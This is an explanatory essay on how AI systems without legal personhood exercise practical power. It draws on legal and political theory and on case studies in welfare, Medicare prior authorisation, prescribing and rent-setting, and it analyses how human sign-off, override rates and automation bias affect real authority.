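# The practical power of AI systems that have no legal personhood

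## What is the difference between legal status and power?

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties of its own, such as a human being, a company, a university or a state. AI systems are not legal persons, and no country's law lets one own money, sign a contract in its own name, or sue. Yet companies and public bodies use AI systems to approve loans, sort job applications, choose what people read and do work that employees used to do, sometimes with little human checking of individual cases. Judging how much this matters requires distinguishing legal status from power, which people tend to conflate in ordinary speech.

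### Legal personhood as a bundle

Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings and have the status from birth, from juristic persons, which are organisations such as limited companies. Some writers call juristic persons artificial or fictional persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes the law as recognising human beings who already exist but creating companies through its own rules. As a result, a court can dissolve a company, or disregard it and hold the people behind it liable, while international law leaves a state very little room to withdraw a human being's legal identity.

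Governments have granted juristic personhood quite freely. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, traces it from Roman towns and religious bodies through guilds and joint-stock companies to rivers, and finds that the motive was administrative and had little to do with moral worth. Somebody needed an entity that could outlive its members, hold assets or answer for debts. So the lack of a mind does not by itself rule out personhood for AI systems, though Baeyaert points out that a company has directors and shareholders whom a court can reach.

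The definition of legal personhood is disputed. Traditionally, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties. Visa Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) lists cases that this definition gets wrong. Animal-welfare statutes plausibly give a dog a right against cruelty, yet hardly any lawyer would call the dog a person. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War were property, but they could stand trial and appeal a conviction. Requiring both rights and duties does not solve the problem, because a baby would then not be a legal person. A New York court used that test in 2014 to refuse rights to a chimpanzee.

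Kurki's bundle theory models legal personhood on ownership. A homeowner has several separate entitlements, such as living in the house, letting it and selling it, and can lose one while keeping the rest. A legal person likewise has a collection of what Kurki calls incidents. Some are passive, meaning the holder need not be able to do anything to have them: protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, standing in court, and the status of victim when a crime occurs. The active incidents include making contracts and running one's affairs without a representative, and being legally responsible for one's own wrongs. A newborn has all the passive incidents and none of the active ones, while an adult of sound mind normally has both kinds.

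An entity can be a legal person without having every incident of personhood, but the theory's main weakness is that it gives no exact number at which personhood begins. *Shaving Ockham*, Fasel's review of Kurki's earlier book on the subject, argues that a simpler rule fits the same cases. Under this rule, a legal person is a holder of fundamental rights, which other people's interests cannot easily override and which the holder or a representative can enforce in court. Babies and companies therefore count as legal persons, while animals and slaves do not.

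Fasel may well be right about animals, the review's main concern, but the bundle is more useful for AI because a legislature could grant the incidents one at a time. It could let an AI system hold a bank account without protecting the system from deletion. Some incidents depend on others, though. As Kurki notes, making a system liable for damages is pointless unless it can also own something to pay with. Alexander and colleagues distrust any partial grant of personhood. They warn that it brings incoherence, and cite slavery, under which courts treated the same human being as a person for some purposes and an object for others.

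### Legal power

Some of the active incidents are powers in a technical legal sense that goes back to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In 1913 Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, which he sorted into claims, privileges, powers and immunities. These categories still organise much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*. A claim is a right that somebody else has a duty to honour, and a privilege is mere freedom to do something. A power is the ability to change legal relations, one's own or someone else's. An immunity is protection against someone else's power.

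Suppose Anna writes to Ben and offers to sell him a field. Once the letter arrives, Ben gains the legal power to bind them both to the sale by posting an acceptance. Until Anna withdraws the offer, he can change her legal position on his own.

Hohfeld distinguished a legal power from the physical ability to perform the act that exercises it. Anyone can post Ben's letter, but if a neighbour's child posts it at his request, Ben is still the one exercising the power. Software that clicks "accept" on an order page is in the child's position. The click may well create a binding contract, but the contract binds the company that deployed the software, under a rule of attribution that treats what a machine does as the act of a person or company. In this strict sense AI systems have no legal power, even when they help to conclude contracts.

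### De facto power

Political scientists usually use "power" in a different sense, best known from Robert Dahl's 1957 definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl gave the example of a man on a street corner who commands passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs the same drivers into a side street does have power over them.

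Dahl measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something when A acts, minus the probability that B does it when A does not. Suppose a lender's staff, working alone, would refuse 40 in 100 applicants of a certain kind. If they refuse 70 in 100 such applicants when software advises refusal, the advice has a power of 0.3 over what they do.

Dahl had people and groups in mind, but his comparison works equally well for a machine, and it does not require the machine to want anything. De facto power, in this broad sense, is the ability to change what happens to people, whether or not the law recognises that ability. A flood has it too, but an AI system differs from a flood because people have arranged for its output to have consequences and could have arranged things differently.

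In the 1974 book *Power: A Radical View*, Steven Lukes objected that Dahl's approach covers only open decisions. He distinguished three forms of power, and AI examples of each are easy to find.

- Deciding. Someone wants a loan, and a lender's model turns the application down.
- Setting the agenda, so that some options never come up for decision. Recruiting software that ranks 500 applications and shows a manager the top 20 leaves the manager free to choose among the 20. It has disposed of the other 480 before the manager looks.
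- Shaping what people want, so that no conflict arises. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening about politics, or about a marriage, may come to hope for different things. That person then acts quite willingly and would report no pressure.

Evidence gets scarcer further down this list. A refused loan leaves a record, and an unread application leaves one if somebody keeps the full ranking. A changed wish may leave none, because identifying the change requires knowing what the person would otherwise have wanted. Critics have raised this objection to Lukes. An experiment can avoid part of the problem by assigning some people to talk to a chatbot and others not to.

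In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) call certain AI systems de facto centres of power and a fourth actor in society beside people, the state and enterprises. They state that this claim concerns function and implies nothing about consciousness or personhood. Their examples cover all three of Lukes's forms of power: screening job applicants, determining loan approvals, curating information and structuring preferences. But the article is conceptual and does not measure how much difference any of these systems makes. Its examples also cannot settle whether a given system has power of its own or merely passes on the power of the organisation that bought it, such as a bank.

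### A river and a credit score

An entity can have legal status without practical power, or practical power without legal status. The Whanganui River in New Zealand is an example of the first. Under the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the river is a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. The Act requires an office, Te Pou Tupua, to exercise those rights and powers on the river's behalf. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one of the two office holders, and a government minister nominates the other. The office holders speak for the river, look after its land, administer its fund and take responsibility for its liabilities.

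The status does have effects. The Act transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua. Officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain other statutes must take its status into account and state in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. Unless it expressly provides otherwise, the Act does not change existing private property rights or any rights to the water itself.

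Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in such cases is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which describes Te Awa Tupua as a living whole "from the mountains to the sea". On either reading, humans make all the decisions. Legal status is also separate from decision-making power when a baby inherits a block of flats, since the baby owns it outright but a guardian sets the rent.

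Conversely, a credit score can have power without legal status. It cannot own property or appear in court, but if a bank refuses every applicant whose score is below 600, an applicant with 590 will be refused. Only the bank has the legal power to lend, but it made its choice when it set the cutoff, and the score then determines the outcome in each case.

One could fairly argue that the bank holds the power and exercises it through the score. That seems right when the score is a simple cutoff that a committee chose and understands. It is less convincing when nobody at the bank knows how the score is produced, or when a loan officer who looked at the file would have approved the loan.

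### Where AI systems stand now

Like credit scores, AI systems are not legal persons. Alexander and colleagues reviewed accident law, copyright and AI safety legislation as of 2025 and found that the law classed AI systems as objects wherever it had ruled on their status. An owner, maker or user therefore has to bear responsibility for any harm the systems do. Baeyaert finds that the European Union, the United States and China are also reluctant to recognise AI systems as persons, though they otherwise regulate AI quite differently. At least four US states, including Utah, have barred AI personhood by statute.

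Two apparent exceptions are minor. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, but Kurki found no clear legal consequence and regards the affair as a marketing stunt. A Virginia statute gives a delivery robot on a pavement the "rights and responsibilities" of a pedestrian. If a driver ran the robot over, though, any compensation would presumably go to its owner. Virginia's traffic code uses similar language about electric bicycles. Kurki suggests reading such provisions as shorthand for applying an existing set of rules to a new kind of object.

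Kurki also proposes three scales for describing an AI system's legal position. The first is whether it has assets and obligations separate from its owner's. The second is whether it can take legally binding steps independently, subject to someone else's veto, or only as an extension of its owner. The third is how much responsibility the system itself bears for its conduct. Under current law, AI systems are at the bottom of all three.

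### Four questions about power

The law gives every AI system the same status, so legal status does not distinguish important systems from trivial ones. A spam filter and a model that screens a country's benefit claims are both objects in law. Four questions about practical effect distinguish them better.

Dahl's test is whether the outcome would have differed without the system. If an insurer's software approves the claims that a clerk would have approved anyway, it saves the insurer time but changes little for the claimants. Answering the question well requires comparing the system's outcomes with those from before it arrived, or with similar cases that people handled alone.

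Many organisations keep a human in charge of the final decision, but the person with formal authority to decide does not always have real authority, meaning control over the result. One piece of evidence of who has real authority is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that a human reviewer changes. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers have stopped checking the recommendations, or that they are good.

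An AI system's power depends partly on how many people it affects. A prejudiced loan officer affects the customers of one branch, but when many lenders rely on the same model, its mistakes recur at all of them. An applicant whom the model wrongly marks down cannot avoid the mistake by applying to another of those lenders.

Revocability is how quickly and easily people can take back a system's power. In principle, they can usually do this very quickly with an AI system. An operator can cancel an account or a password within minutes, whereas ending the Whanganui River's personhood would take an Act of Parliament. In practice, revocability depends on whether anyone is left to do the work. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers keeps every legal right to switch off the model that assesses loan applications, but it would then have nobody to read them.

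## Which consequential decisions do deployed AI systems already make?

Public agencies, insurers, clinics and landlords use software to decide what individual people receive or pay. Some of this software uses machine learning to derive its scoring method from past cases, and some follows a rule that an official wrote. The difference may matter little to the person affected, because a crude rule can do as much damage as a sophisticated model.

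### Public benefits

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a crude rule to recover welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid. For each person, the program received the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office and the fortnightly income that the person had reported to the welfare agency. It divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

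Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The agency would then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

The next steps were largely automatic. The agency wrote to ask for an explanation, and if it got no satisfactory answer, it recorded a debt, which it could pass to collectors or deduct from a tax refund. People had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips several years old. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its peak the scheme handled about that many a week.

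The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals repeatedly rejected the averaging method, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the agency kept using the method. It stopped in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government settled a class action in 2021 and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

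Robodebt involved no machine learning, and a clerk with a calculator could have applied its rule. Automation let the agency apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without anyone looking at their files. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that officials had legal advice against the method before the scheme began, so this was not a case of officials losing control of software.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine-learning model from 2013 to give benefit claims a risk score. The model was trained on past applications, and foreign nationality raised the score. Officials examined the claims with the highest scores but did not learn why a particular claim had scored high. If they found a fault, even a parent's failure to pay a small part of the childcare bill, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit, often many thousands of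 euros.

The Dutch tax authority's model only chose families for scrutiny. People made the all-or-nothing repayment rule that ruined them, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019, so parents who appealed before then had little chance of winning. The authority also found many of the victims without the model, by investigating everyone who used a suspect childcare agency. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

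A British system still in use in 2025 has a similar design with lower stakes. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag requests that are likely to be fraudulent, and a caseworker reviews those requests before any money is paid. About eight million people receive Universal Credit, but the model affects only those who ask for an advance.

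The department's internal analysis, released in 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model picked out. The department responded that a caseworker makes the decision. That is a partial answer at best, because a claimant with no savings suffers from the delay even if the caseworker approves the advance. A claimant who is refused an advance can ask the department to look again but cannot appeal to a tribunal.

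### Medical cover

Many American insurers require prior authorisation, which means they pay for certain treatments only if the doctor gets their approval first. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, finds that insurers in three markets denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025. Original Medicare, the federal government's insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, had rarely required prior authorisation.

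In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one private technology company reviews requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The pilot excludes emergency care.

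CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the procedure. The doctor sends the company the patient's details, codes for the diagnosis and proposed treatment, and supporting records such as visit notes, scans and earlier treatments. The company normally has three days to affirm or refuse the request. CMS wants software to affirm requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician must review every refusal. This requirement doesn't guarantee that the clinician reviews the case closely.

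Medicare's regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that in practice they have no choice. If the company affirms a request, the contractor will generally pay, and if the company refuses, the contractor must deny the claim. A doctor can treat the patient without making a request, but the same company then reviews the claim before payment. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The decision does not settle how much of that authority rests with the companies' software and how much with their clinicians.

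A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A formal appeal is harder to get because only a denied claim can be appealed, and there is no claim until somebody has provided the treatment. The patient or the doctor must therefore first risk having to pay for it. According to *July WISeR Updates* (2026) by Virtix Health, the company that reviews requests in Washington, doctors with an average approval rate of at least 80% can get a year's exemption from review.

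Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the companies receive a share of the spending that their refusals avoid, but lose that payment if a resubmission or an appeal reverses the refusal. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments to companies that are slow or inaccurate. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the programme's records, found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10%. That looks like a weak deterrent, at least for refusals that nobody challenges. CMS can also expel a company from the pilot, which is a much stronger deterrent if the company believes CMS would do it.

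About 6.4 million people with original Medicare live in the six states, but only about 207,500 of them had one of the covered treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Records obtained by EFF show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The figures come from CMS, so EFF's role as a litigant gives little reason to doubt them, but they don't show how many of the refusals were wrong. In a June 2026 letter released by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), lawmakers asked CMS for approval, refusal and appeal rates in each state.

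Delay was also a problem, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies over failures in the first three months. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

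The best evidence on outcomes comes from a study by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota. They compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the pilot states had steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected from trends elsewhere, and the other targeted treatments nearly 20% less often. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

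Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that the use of untargeted treatments did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the drop came from people in those states seeing doctors less. The records also include patients who are not on Medicare, so if the pilot did not affect their care, the drop among Medicare patients was larger than the published figures.

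WISeR therefore has considerable power by Dahl's test, but the study measures the power of the whole programme. The comparison states had no equivalent requirement, so the study does not compare review by software with review by people. A paper form and a human reviewer might have deterred just as many doctors. In Ohio, for example, the company responsible, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did so, Ohio's doctors faced extra paperwork and delay but no real review. The researchers also do not know whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary.

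Congress could still end the pilot. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, though in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December 2026.

The dispute over nH Predict is older and concerns insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to original Medicare. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the program to estimate how many days of care a patient needs after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

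Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. According to internal documents cited by Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, the 2023 target for staff was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the AI program's projection, and they risked discipline if they missed it. If that is accurate, staff had to treat the prediction almost as an order, regardless of who signed the denial.

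The complaint alleges that only 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, so it is not an overall error rate, though news reports have often presented it as one. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged denials may have been sounder. But some patients with strong cases, such as a 91-year-old recovering from a fracture, may lack the energy to appeal. Across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Whatever the true error rate, appeals are a poor check on a system when they succeed this often but so few people file them.

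No court has yet decided what role nH Predict played. UnitedHealth has said that the program guides care and does not make coverage decisions. The surviving contract claims are based on plan documents in which the company promised that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. In 2025 UnitedHealth asked the judge to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the program had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The judge refused (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's Payer Issues).

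In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least in part in six of seven categories (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against class-wide damages (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Nearly three years after the suit began, the plaintiffs were still trying to represent a class, which could include thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin's 2023 article on the complaint.

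### Prescribing

In the insurance cases, software affects who pays for a treatment a doctor has chosen. Utah has gone further and allowed AI systems to issue prescriptions. The state's first pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers renewals of nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The patient identifies the medicine and answers questions about symptoms and side effects, and the system renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could renew prescriptions without their prior approval.

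In Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

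For the first 100 patients, a physician can catch a mistaken prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. From the 101st on, the patient may already be using the medicine when a physician sees the mistake. A few hundred cases can reveal a common fault but are unlikely to reveal a rare one. If a harmful error occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions, there is about a 60% chance that the first 500 contain none. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, and the restriction to topical treatments is probably a better safeguard than the reviews.

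There is little evidence on errors. Before its pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But the company ran that comparison itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. Nolla's pilot is only two months old. Patients who disagree with either system can see a doctor as usual, which is much easier than a Medicare appeal. Being able to see a doctor helps less when the system prescribes something it should not have, since the patient may have no reason to object.

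Writing a prescription exercises a legal power in Hohfeld's sense, because it changes what a pharmacist may lawfully hand over. Utah's pilots therefore come closer than the other cases here to giving software a legal power of its own. Formally, though, the state deals with the company. A 2024 statute lets Utah's AI office agree to relax particular rules for a limited time in return for supervision, and the state can end the arrangement. The legislature passed its ban on AI personhood in the same year. The two laws are consistent, because a regulator can permit a system to act while leaving all the rights and duties with the company that runs it.

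### Rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for their available flats each day. The software receives data on individual leases, including the rents tenants actually pay and when their leases end, and on how many flats stand empty. Until recently this included confidential data from competing landlords. A property manager can accept or change the recommendation, and some landlords set the software to accept recommendations automatically within certain limits.

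RealPage and some of its former employees disagree about how often landlords follow its software's rent recommendations. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them, while RealPage has said that landlords accept fewer than half. Even at the lower rate, the software would have plenty of influence, since a landlord who rejects a recommended increase of $100 may settle on $60.

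The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. They argued that landlords who feed confidential data into the same program and follow its rent recommendations are no longer really competing with one another. The complaint was about rivals sharing data, so a landlord using similar software only on its own records would not have raised the same problem.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tried to separate the effect of better forecasting from that of weaker competition. Landlords who adopted pricing software raised rents faster than others when demand was strong and cut them faster when it was weak, which suggests that the software helps them respond to the market. The economists then tested whether rents fitted a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit or one in which users of the same software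 maximise their joint profit. The joint model fitted better and implied an extra charge of about $25 a month per flat.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers used a related method in December 2024 and estimated that the software added an average of $70 a month to affected tenants' rent, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. It also estimated that RealPage's software was used to price about one in ten American rental homes. Nobody can observe the rents landlords would have charged without the software, so this estimate and the earlier one both depend on assumptions about how landlords compete. The gap between the two is a fair indication of how uncertain the size of the effect is.

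In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department, without admitting wrongdoing. Under its terms, landlords could keep using RealPage's software, but the software could no longer use rivals' confidential data when recommending rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. In a separate class action, about 26 landlords and property managers, including Greystar, agreed in 2025 to pay tenants more than $140 million.

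When software recommends a rent, the tenant has less recourse than a benefit claimant or a patient. The tenant sees only a price, has no refusal to appeal, and often can't tell that software was involved. Moving to escape a high rent may not help, because other local landlords may use the same program.

### The four questions applied

| Domain | Would the outcome have differed? | Who has real authority? | How many people does it affect? | How easily can people withdraw the power? |
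|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Yes under Robodebt. Less clear for the Dutch and British models, which select cases for officials to examine | The averaging rule under Robodebt; officials in the other two, but only over the cases they see | About 433,000 under Robodebt; roughly 40,000 recognised Dutch parents | Easily in principle, but Robodebt survived more than two years of adverse tribunal rulings |
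| Medical cover | Targeted treatments fell by 15 to nearly 20% under WISeR; the software's share of the drop is unknown | The review companies under WISeR; disputed for nH Predict | About 207,500 people in the WISeR states had a covered treatment in 2024 | CMS can remove a company, and Congress can stop the funding |
| Prescribing | Unknown | A physician for Nolla's first 100 patients, then largely the software | Hundreds in the early stages of Nolla's pilot | Very easily: the state can end the pilot, and patients can return to doctors |
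| Rents | Probably, by an estimated $25 to $70 a month | Disputed: reported acceptance ranges from under half to 90% | About one in ten US rental homes | A landlord can stop at any time, but tenants cannot make it stop |

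## When a human signs off, who decides?

Many AI systems used in benefits and insurance leave the final decision to a person. A caseworker decides each flagged request for a Universal Credit advance, and a clinician must review every refusal under WISeR. That person's control over the outcome depends largely on what they know about the case when they sign.

### Why a boss follows a subordinate

Economists studied this problem in companies long before it arose with AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

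In their model, a boss hires a subordinate to look for a project. Several are available, some of them bad for the boss, and at first neither knows which is which. Both can put effort into finding out. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends the one he likes best. The boss could reject it, but she would then have to choose blindly or do nothing, and on average she does better by accepting. She has formal authority throughout, but he has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not.

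The model also predicts how hard the boss will try to inform herself. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, e the probability that the subordinate is informed, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite project. She gets B if she is informed and can expect eαB if she isn't, so being informed is worth (1 − eα)B to her. Suppose B is 100 and α is 0.8. Being informed is worth 60 to her if the subordinate is informed half the time, but only 28 if he is informed nine times out of ten, so she will make less effort in the second case.

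A benefits caseworker can be in the boss's position, with an AI system as the subordinate. The system might recommend refusing a claim after processing the whole file, when she has seen only a summary. Reading the file properly would take half an hour, and she has 40 files to clear that day. Without reading it, she can only accept the recommendation or overrule it on a hunch. She knows the system is usually right, so she accepts. She has the same formal authority as before the system arrived, but the system has determined the result.

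The model implies that a system gains real authority as it improves, because checking it becomes less worthwhile. Consistent with this, Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A caseworker can reasonably follow a system that is usually right, and claimants may be better off if she does. But if she stops reading files, she will miss the unusual case that the system gets wrong. She may also fail to notice that its recommendations serve someone else, such as a contractor that earns more when it refuses more claims. In the model, a low α gives the boss a reason to check more, but a real reviewer may not know that α is low.

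Workload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole argue that some overload is good for a company, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. Overruling software does not reduce its effort, so overloading its reviewers weakens control without this benefit. The same applies to employees who check the work of AI agents inside AI companies.

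### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 files and, working alone, would have decided 150 of them differently from the system. After seeing its output, she overrides it on only 20 of those. The system has therefore changed the outcome in 130 files, which is 13% of the total and 87% of those on which they would have differed. Her override rate of 2% understates how often her own judgment would have differed from the system's.

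The table compares her office, A, with two other imaginary offices that also handle 1,000 files each.

| Office | Files on which the reviewer alone would have differed | Overrides after seeing the output | Override rate | Outcomes the system changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 20 | 2% | 130 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| C | 500 | 100 | 10% | 400 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but the system in B has no power over the outcomes. The reviewer in C overrides five times as often as the one in A, yet the system in C changes three times as many outcomes. An override rate therefore cannot measure a system's power without the figures in the second column.

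An ordinary log of overrides does not contain those figures, but an organisation can obtain them by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases, or by asking reviewers to record a decision before they see it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping three records for each case: the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. Even then, reviewers who have used the system for years may have picked up its biases. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people kept making a biased system's mistakes after they stopped receiving its advice.

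Reviewers who rarely override a system can still have power over it. Aghion and Tirole note that subordinates do not propose projects they expect the boss to reject. Similarly, if a developer adjusts a system until reviewers stop objecting, the override rate falls because the reviewers' objections have changed the system.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared judges' decisions with and without a recommendation from a risk assessment. At each of 1,891 hearings, a judge decided whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every hearing, based on the person's age and criminal history, but showed it to the judge in only a random half of them.

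The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 30.1% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the 75.5% figure alone could make the software seem more influential than it was. The increase amounts to less than a fifth of the cases in which the judge and the software would otherwise have differed, compared with 87% in the imaginary office A.

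The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate either. The published results are good evidence about that courtroom, but they cover only one judge.

### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers often test for the first kind of error by planting mistakes in the advice.

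*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice.

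*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this problem by recording what medical experts thought before they saw any advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and could then revise their estimates after seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, the revised estimate crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of the 560.

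Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, the cadets received advice that they were told came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way.

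However, the cadets were better at the task to begin with, averaging 77% in the practice round against 52% for the public. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group. Either difference could explain part of the result.

In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations on whom to hire or lend to. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the two systems' recommendations equally often, in 55% of cases, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. In an account of the same project, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the 55% figure, which includes decisions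 that the professionals would have made anyway.

An older experiment on mammograms found much greater deference. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

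These percentages are not directly comparable because the mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice, while the 7% in the tissue experiment is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The tasks also differ in how easily people can check the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

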